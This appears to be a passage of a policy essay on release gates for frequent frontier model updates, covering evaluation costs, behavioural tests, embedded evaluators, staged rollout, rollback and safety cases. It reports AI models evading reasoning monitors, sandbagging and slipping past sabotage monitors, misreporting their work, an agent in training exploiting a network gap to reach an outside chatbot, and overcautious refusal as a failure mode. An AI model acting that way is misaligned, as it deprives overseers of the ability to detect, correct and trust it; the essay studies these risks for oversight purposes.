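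The graders also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, particularly to detect deception. That evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and thezvi relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. A fall in the measured rate of deception could therefore mean either that the model is more honest or that the grader is missing more of its deception.

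Models rarely recognise the method as a test, which is an important advantage over written tests. Outsiders can also use a less accurate version, which replaces OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. This change raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the simulation still identified which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons.

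For agents, the simulation has to include tools, because an untested model using real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code, the earlier run and a record of past responses, its imitation was so realistic that an AI judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

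### Adding behaviour to the gate

A behavioural gate would test whether the update refuses dangerous requests, stays within its instructions and reports its work honestly. It needs hard tests for rare, severe failures and replayed conversations for common ones. Each severe behaviour needs its own acceptance criterion. Most of these tests can run automatically, so the developer could add them to the same pipeline as the capability tests.

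Pass marks for behaviour tests are harder to justify than those for capability tests. Experts can at least try to estimate what biology score would mean that a model could help a novice make a weapon. But the harm from misbehaviour depends on how often it happens, how bad it is and how many people use the model. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sends 20 messages a week, a behaviour that affects one message in 200,000, about the rarest that OpenAI's simulation can measure, will occur 120,000 times a week. That might be tolerable for unearned praise but would be appalling for encouragement of suicide. Testing cannot determine where the limit should lie between those two.

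Most users lose little if a model scores low on dangerous abilities, but a model can behave too cautiously as well as too recklessly. A model that refuses everything would pass any test of harmful compliance, and one that asks permission at every step would never exceed its scope. Behavioural criteria therefore have to pair a maximum rate of harmful answers with a minimum rate of help with legitimate requests, and a limit on overstepping with a minimum share of tasks completed without overstepping.

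Comparing the update with an earlier version avoids some of these judgements, but the result depends on which version the developer chooses. On long conversations about self-harm, the August version of Sol would easily pass against the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant and fail against the June version. Users had the June version, so a fair comparison should include it even if the developer uses a different reference model for capabilities. For severe behaviour, the developer could require each update to match the best version it has released, within a margin for error.

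The developer should publish these limits before it tests the update, because many of them rest on value judgements that others may reasonably dispute. If OpenAI had published a limit on misreported work before September, anyone could have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

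## What evaluations cost and how often models change

Larger evaluation suites, new elicitation and behavioural tests all make a release test more reliable, but the developer has to repeat much of that work for every update. Whether the developer can keep up depends on how often it releases updates and how much computing, expert labour and time each round of tests takes.

### Fifteen releases in under seven months

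The table lists OpenAI's language model releases from May to November 2026, excluding image and voice models. Several dates come from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies the company's release notes but misses many launches. The first date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), and the June update comes from Gangwar's *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (2026). Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* places the release of GPT-6.1 Sol at OpenAI's developer conference, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

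| Date in 2026 | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | New default model in ChatGPT |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant update | Clearer replies, with fewer long lists |
| By 25 June | GPT-5.5 Instant update | More conversational, better with several requirements at once |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | New family, after a limited preview on 26 June |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | New versions for ChatGPT |
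| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | New flagship |
| September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Cheaper GPT-6 models |
| September or October | GPT-6.1 Sol | Upgrade of GPT-6 Sol |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | New versions for ChatGPT |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Low-cost model for work and programming |
| 29 October | GPT-6 Luna | Shorter and less flattering replies |
| 30 October | GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Life sciences model for approved customers |
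| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Security model for vetted customers |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | New flagship and everyday model |
| 23 November | GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT | GPT-6.2 Sol adapted for conversation |

The average gap between releases is about 14 days, which would make roughly 25 a year. About half of the releases were plainly new versions of existing models. OpenAI already writes safety documents at nearly this pace. Its *Deployment safety* lists a separate addendum for the 29 October update, which mainly changed the model's tone.

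The last entry shows why even a gap of six days can matter. According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026), OpenAI based the chat version on GPT-6.2 Sol, which it had rated below High for AI self-improvement. But GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the chat version meets the High threshold. If both are right, either adapting the model for conversation took it over the threshold, or Sol was already close enough that a new assessment changed the rating. GeekWeek may be wrong, because the OpenAI passage it quotes covers only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

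Competitors' releases can also make an assessment out of date, since attackers may combine several companies' models. Epoch AI found that the lead on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026. The median leader held the top spot for about seven weeks. A developer that spends seven weeks on a threat analysis will therefore often finish it after another model has taken the lead.

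### Computing

Public prices give a rough idea of what an automated test costs. OpenAI charges $40 for a million tokens of output from GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 for new input and $0.40 for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed. A cyber test similar to the largest hacking runs by McFadyen and colleagues might have 71 challenges, with five attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt. It would use 17.75 billion tokens, which would cost $710,000 if they were all output and $7,100 if they were all cached input.

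An agent mostly rereads its own earlier work, so the bill should be nearer the lower figure. With an invented mix of 90% cached input, 8% new input and 2% output:

cost = 17,750 × (0.90 × $0.40 + 0.08 × $8 + 0.02 × $40) ≈ $32,000

Also running the reference model and the latest release would bring the total to about $96,000 at the same prices. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, because its prices presumably include a profit.

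Very hard tasks need a larger budget for each attempt. Epoch AI allowed $300 or 72 hours per problem in its FrontierMath runs on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A suite of 100 dangerous tasks with the same limits would cost up to $30,000 per model but could finish in three days, because the tasks can run at the same time.

Repeating an old test tends to get cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. But newer models can use larger budgets, so a developer that wants to measure their full ability may have to spend the savings on longer runs.

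Attacking the safeguards can cost far more than measuring capabilities. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks before the July release would cost $1.4 million, nearly 15 times the cost of the three-model cyber test.

### Expert labour

Writing the questions also costs money. OpenAI explains that PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the 350 virology questions in the August system card, and that SecureBio recruited another 36 virology experts for its study of the test. If each question took six hours of expert time at $100 an hour, the set would cost $210,000. Replacing it every six months would cost $420,000 a year. Both rates are invented, but the estimate suggests that for biology the questions may cost more than the computing.

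Developers can't easily buy more of the most specialised evaluation work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. METR, one of the best known, accepts access and tokens from companies but no payment for its risk assessments, so a developer can't pay it to cover more updates.

These projects can take skilled people weeks. METR reports that one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer releasing models at OpenAI's pace would have released another before the exercise ended.

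### Calendar time

Human trials take the longest. A randomised trial with 153 people measured how much AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. It ran from June to August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. At its recent pace, OpenAI would make about 17 releases in the eight months between the start of the trial and publication. A developer with early access to the data could have acted before publication, but even data available in August would have come too late for a decision about a model due out in July.

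Written reviews are also slow compared with releases. METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and published its review on 8 May, more than two months after the report. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards before previewing the model, according to *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). Extra staff can shorten some of this work, but testers still need time to learn from one result before they design the next attack.

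### What outside evaluators can do in a week

Outside evaluators often get less than the 20 business days the European Code of Practice recommends as a minimum. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside teams had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can try basic prompts, public benchmarks and standard attacks, which tend to find only obvious problems. In that time, evaluators usually can't build new tools, adapt their tests to the model or repeat failed runs. Those steps reduce the elicitation gap, so a short evaluation is most likely to miss abilities that are hard to bring out.

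Longer access also has a drawback: the developer may keep training the model during those 20 days, so the released version may differ considerably from the one outsiders tested. The developer can freeze the model and delay the release, or keep improving it and rely on comparing checkpoints with the launch model, as OpenAI did.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might be suitable |
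|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the model, including versions without refusals, with little information about it | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Fine-tune the model and see some of its internal signals, with substantial information | A significant rise in capability |
| 3 | Inspect and change the model's internals, with comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

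If evaluators' time is scarce, it makes sense to give them only the lightest access, level 1, for minor updates. But somebody must first establish that an update is minor, and level 1 excludes fine-tuning, which has been the most reliable way to recover hidden abilities. Outside evaluators could therefore get level 2 access to a random sample of updates instead of level 1 access to all of them.

Outsiders also need continued access to older models to repeat an evaluation. This matters especially for a gate, which relies on the reference model. Releasebot reports that OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex on 14 October but kept it available through its API. A developer that withdraws a reference model from sale should keep a working copy for testers.

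### Embedded evaluators

*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work inside a company for an extended period. They could save time on each update because they would already know the company's tools and people. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unfavourable report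 than an evaluator without such ties.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and that METR may publicly challenge a redaction. SecureBio has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

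OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer. Goodfire will analyse models' internal signals during training. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are sufficient.

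Apollo's access at OpenAI is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can examine only agreed models, periods and questions, and can speak only to staff authorised by OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

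None of these first projects at OpenAI is a check of the dangerous capability scores for each update. At its recent pace, the company would release about eight models during Apollo's four months. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready, which is the closest any of the projects comes to reviewing a release gate.

### A yearly budget for three policies

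The budget below compares three policies using invented figures. A developer releases 25 updates a year. A full reassessment costs $4 million and takes six weeks, including four for outside evaluators. A gate costs $200,000 per update and takes one week, and maintaining the suite costs $1 million a year. One update in ten fails the gate and goes to a full reassessment.

- Full reassessment each time: 25 × $4 million = $100 million
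- Gate each time, with a full reassessment every six months: $5 million for gates + $10 million for failed updates + $8 million for scheduled reassessments + $1 million for the suite = $24 million
- Gate only: $5 million + $10 million + $1 million = $16 million

The six-month schedule resembles the reporting rule in the European Code. It adds $8 million to the cost of using the gate alone, but without it the developer might compare updates with the same reference model for years. The added cost may be smaller in practice, because an update that fails the gate but passes a full reassessment can also become a new reference model.

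The next table changes one input at a time, with costs in millions of dollars.

| Input changed | Full reassessment each time | Gate plus six-monthly reassessment | Gate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 24 | 16 |
| The gate costs twice as much | 100 | 29 | 21 |
| A full reassessment costs half as much | 50 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 updates a year instead of 25 | 40 | 15 | 7 |
| 40% of updates fail the gate | 100 | 54 | 46 |
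| 99% of updates fail the gate | 100 | 113 | 105 |

Whether the gate saves money depends on the failure rate. A suite of 20 small tests could fail 99% of updates even if every update were harmless. Lowering that rate to 10% takes far more questions. In this budget, each percentage point of failures costs $1 million a year, so a developer could spend several million dollars on new questions and still save money.

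For the largest companies, finding specialists may be a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That minimum averages $200 million a year, twice the cost of the most expensive policy considered here. If each full reassessment needs 20 outside experts for four weeks, reassessing every update would take 2,000 person-weeks a year. One developer would then need about 43 people working full time, equivalent to seven teams the size of Apollo's. A gate with scheduled reassessments would need about eight people.

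Fully reassessing every update would also delay releases. If a developer updated its model every two weeks and each assessment took six weeks, three assessments would always be under way, and every improvement would reach users at least six weeks late.

### Slower updates or automated tests

One reply to the cost argument is that the developer chooses how often it releases updates. If it combined the 25 updates into six larger ones, it could fully reassess each for a total of $24 million, which is also what the gate with six-monthly reassessments would cost. Outside experts would need to work about 480 person-weeks instead of 360, but no update would depend on the gate's assumptions. Many users could probably have waited for the changes of tone that OpenAI made in May, June and October.

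Other changes are harder to postpone. Mynavi News reports that the 23 November update raised compliance with OpenAI's safety policies in difficult conversations with minors from 77–80% to 91–94%. Delaying it would have left minors using the less safe model for longer. Bundling more changes into each update also makes it harder to trace a new problem to one change in training. And a two-month interval is longer than the median time a model leads Epoch's index, which is seven weeks, so a developer that slowed down alone would risk losing customers to competitors.

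The other reply is to automate more of the testing. AI agents can already run tasks, grade answers and read the records of failed attempts. But automating the gate further would save little because it is already cheap. In the example, halving its cost would save $2.5 million a year, while halving the cost of a full reassessment would save $9 million. Much of a full reassessment is expert judgement, attacks by human testers and sometimes laboratory trials, which are the hardest parts to automate.

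Automated reviewers can also miss dangerous behaviour. One of METR's planned assessments at OpenAI will examine whether the company's own systems can recognise it, although the scope of the assessment was still under discussion in November. Until a developer has such results for its own reviewing software, it should have people check a random sample of the records, including those the software passed as harmless.

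## After release: monitoring, rollback and expiry

An update that passes its evaluation suite in March may still be on sale in September. By then, someone may have published a better hacking tool or found a mistake in the reference model's scores, and either would weaken the case for release even though the model hasn't changed. The developer needs to decide before release what would end permission to offer the update, because once millions of people are using it, the company has strong reasons to keep it available.

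A developer can end the permission by requiring a full reassessment of the next updates, or by restricting and withdrawing versions that people already use. Requiring reassessment only delays new releases, so a developer can do it on fairly weak evidence. Withdrawing a version disrupts its users, so it calls for stronger evidence or a more serious danger.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The stated use matters because deployments vary in type and degree (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). For example, a case for giving GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers wouldn't support releasing it to everyone.

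The five-premise argument for relying on an earlier assessment is a small safety case. When AISI announced its research on safety cases, it judged that capability evaluations were sufficient as long as models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Once OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity, it can no longer argue that the model lacks the abilities needed for severe cyber harm. The safety case then depends on safeguards, access rules and monitoring, any of which can fail after release.

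Cârlan and colleagues proposed *dynamic safety cases* in 2024 to deal with such changes. The developer ties each assumption in the safety argument to an indicator and monitors that indicator for as long as the system is in use.

### Watching one assumption

Take the assumption that no public tool raises a model's score on the cyber suite by more than 5 points. In this invented example, experts consider a score of 30% dangerous. The developer has set the pass mark at 22%, and 5 of the 8 points between them are there to cover better tools. An update has passed with 20%. A developer could watch the assumption like this:

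1. It writes the assumption as a claim that a measurement could refute, and records every release and pass mark that depends on it.
2. It chooses the indicator, here the difference between the update's score with the best public tool and its score with the developer's own set-up. Every two weeks, testers try new tools on the same 500 tasks.
3. It allows for error. If a tool changes the result on 20% of the tasks, the allowance is about 3.3 points, so the data support the assumption only while the measured gain is below about 1.7 points.
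4. It names the person who must act when the data stop supporting the assumption, and sets a deadline.
5. If that happens, this person looks up everything that depends on the assumption and closes the gate for cybersecurity.
6. The developer retests the update and the reference model with the new tool, revises the safety margin and reopens the gate only if the argument holds again.

Suppose a tool published in July adds 7 points. The update's estimated score rises to 27%, still below the dangerous level, but only 3 points remain for new prompts, failed safeguards and everything else the margin had to cover. The developer can reasonably keep the update available while it retests. If the tool adds 12 points, the estimate is 32% and the developer has to restrict the update at once. Going back to the previous version may not help, because the tool could improve that version just as much.

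This indicator can't detect a private tool that only attackers have. Other indicators can fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI monitors all tool-assisted use of GPT-6 Astra outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour. But when its researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. A low number of alerts could therefore mean that the model is behaving well or that it is hiding misbehaviour. The developer can check by regularly giving the monitor records of known misbehaviour and counting how many it catches. If it misses too many, the developer should treat the assumption that the monitor supports as failed.

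Developers can't monitor an assumption they haven't written down. Anthropic's August risk report lists the adequacy of its threat modelling as one of its eight numbered claims, which at least makes that assumption explicit. No test could confirm the claim, but a developer can look for incidents that match none of its listed threats. A single such incident is reason enough to redo the threat analysis, and the Hugging Face attack would probably have been one.

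### Staged rollout

In a *staged rollout*, the developer gives the update to a small, random share of users before everyone gets it. It might start with 1% of conversations for two days, go to 10% for a week and then release the update fully. Before starting, the developer writes down *stop conditions*, such as one confirmed case of serious harm, a rise in flagged replies past a set limit or a failure of the monitoring system. It keeps the old version and its filters running so that it can switch everyone back within minutes.

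This works well for common problems. For rare ones, the developer needs a great many conversations. If something happens in one conversation in a million, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3.0 million

If an update doubles the rate of the event from one in a million conversations to two, an 80% chance of detecting the increase requires about 18.6 million conversations with each version. Both conversation counts assume that the monitor recognises every case, and they double if it recognises only half.

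ChatGPT has enough traffic for this. If each of its 1.2 billion weekly users has five conversations a week, 1% of the traffic is about 8.6 million conversations a day. OpenAI would collect 3 million in a little over eight hours and 18.6 million in just over two days. A developer with a million conversations a day would need 300 days to collect 3 million from a 1% share, so it would have to use a much larger share, which defeats much of the purpose of a small first stage. Skipping that stage would be risky for OpenAI, though, because at full traffic a one-in-a-million event would happen about 860 times a day.

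The calculation is less reassuring for deliberate misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attempt to get help with a weapon, three million conversations would contain about 30 attempts. Even if all 30 failed, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. Skilled attackers may also wait until the rollout is over. A successful attempt may look like an ordinary chemistry question, and the harm may follow months later. A rollout is a good test of how an update behaves with ordinary users, but it can't replace the dangerous capability evaluations.

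### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback changes which model answers future requests, but it does not undo what the update has already done. If the update wrote a working attack for someone, that person still has the code. If it acted as an agent, the rollback does not recall the emails it sent or the software it published. OpenAI's training guidelines, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, cover another lasting effect. A misaligned model may have generated data for other models or graded their work, so a developer should be able to find all such uses and remove their effects.

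Rollback can also bring back old faults. OpenAI's November update to ChatGPT handled difficult conversations with minors much more safely than the previous version, so if OpenAI had withdrawn it over a cyber problem, those conversations would have become less safe again. A developer may do better to switch off one tool or tighten one filter than to roll back the whole update.

Monitoring, rollback and expiry don't work once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy them, run them offline and train away the refusals. The developer can delete its own download page, but it can't recall the copies or find out who uses them, so letting the release permission expire wouldn't stop people using the model. The developer would need a wider safety margin from the start and tests that include fine-tuning, since every user will be able to fine-tune. If an assumption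 fails later, the developer can correct for it only in the next release.

Speed matters even when a rollback is possible. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in the company's network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company then paused training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

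In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to its model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a job needs permission each time it requests output from a model, and that a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. But most of the delay in September was between the alert and the decision, and a faster cutoff wouldn't have shortened that. OpenAI's guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Someone had begun looking within three minutes, so that rule might not have stopped the job either, whereas a rule to pause first and review afterwards would have.

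Control Room covers research, and Raj reports that OpenAI already had separate systems for taking down released models. If Control Room breaks, it rejects all requests. That is sensible for experiments, but doing the same for a released product would cut off everyone who uses ChatGPT. A released product can instead fall back to the last approved version.

### Events that end the permission

The table lists events that should close the gate, and what would justify opening it again.

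| Event | What it puts in doubt | Immediate response | What would reopen the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident or near miss | The judgement that the risk was acceptable | Close the gate in that category, and restrict the released version if it could happen again | A known cause, and a test that would have caught it |
| Better elicitation method | All scores from the old method | Close the gate wherever the method could raise scores | New scores for the update and the reference model |
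| Saturated test | The suite's ability to detect a gain | Close the gate in that category | A harder test, run on both models |
| Flaw in the reference model's assessment | Every release that relied on the comparison | Stop using that reference model, and review those releases | A corrected assessment or a new reference model |
| Expiry date | Assumptions that nobody has checked recently | Close the gate in all categories | A full reassessment |

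A flaw in the reference model's assessment affects the most updates. If a developer has approved eight updates by comparison with one model, all eight approvals are no longer justified once the flaw is found. The EU's Code of Practice gives a provider six months to replace such a reference model, but a careful developer would not approve new updates by comparison with it in the meantime.

The expiry date guards against failures that nobody notices. Six months would fit OpenAI's schedule under European rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

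*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, argues that a model's attempt to do something forbidden should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Attempts are more common than disasters, so they give earlier warning. But if every blocked attempt halted releases, a developer with a sensitive monitor might never release anything, and would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. A workable compromise is to record every attempt and halt releases when the rate rises above a set limit or a new kind of attempt appears.

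### What developers have promised

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

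The guidelines call for records that nobody can alter, limits on how often a model may recognise tests, and live monitoring that can pause a run. Several senior people review each safety case, and any of them can veto the run. The managers in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. They therefore don't settle when permission for a released update should end. thezvi thought that following them fully would be "miles ahead" of current practice, but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

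By November, OpenAI had gone further and linked every research job that runs agents to an approved safety case. 日本時事新聞 reports that, after release, AI agents and human reviewers also search across accounts for signs of cyberattacks, biological misuse and misbehaviour by the models themselves, and that the company investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm. These practices could supply many of the indicators a release gate needs, but OpenAI would still have to state which readings would end a model's release permission.

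Anthropic took a broader step on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause like this protects against faults that no indicator has picked up. But a company that chooses to pause can also resume when it likes, so outsiders would need to know what it is waiting for.

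Six companies, including both of these, had also signed a White House commitment in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a plan built around internal controls and independent audits. If a company had written expiry rules, an auditor could check whether it followed them.

### Who could withdraw permission

Staff on call are the only people who can act within minutes. They need authority to pause an update without asking anyone. They also need clear stop conditions, because they may not understand what they are seeing. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw early signs of the agents' message board and advised that the run didn't need to stop.

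Senior managers understand the model and can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of withdrawing it, but they are also responsible for launches. Giving several of them a separate veto, as OpenAI does for training, helps with this conflict. Suppose three managers each have an independent 60% chance of recognising a real danger. If any one of them can stop the update, the chance that at least one does so is 94% (1 − 0.4³). If all three must agree to stop it, the chance falls to 22% (0.6³). Managers who read the same reports will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit is smaller.

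A board committee is further removed from the launch. OpenAI's committee has four members and can delay a release until the company adds safeguards, according to *Who is Zico Kolter?*, The Independent's profile of the professor who leads it. California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight part of their 2025 agreements with the company. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, so outsiders can't judge how it uses its power. A committee that meets occasionally is better suited to deciding whether to restore a permission than to ending one in an emergency.

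Outside assessors don't depend on the product's success in the same way. At OpenAI, though, their first projects focus on training and internal use, and their task is to investigate and publish. A developer could give them the narrower power to declare that a particular assumption has failed, which suits their skills. The gate would then close automatically, and the developer would still decide what to do about versions already on sale.

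Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body that might take on some of this work. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Shared rules would reduce a company's fear of losing customers to a rival if it withdraws a model, but the companies would also have an interest in keeping those rules mild.

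A government can act against a developer's wishes, which none of the others can reliably do. The European Commission already has the power to order a recall. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't want that role, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it rules out trying to impose requirements on developers. In the United States, states have turned to the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit is too slow to halt a faulty update, and officials usually know less about a model than its developer does. Still, Amodei accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something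 looks wrong.

These powers can work together if stopping an update is easier than restarting it. An on-call engineer could suspend an update on their own, but restoring it would require a written correction to the safety case and the agreement of someone who was not involved in the launch.
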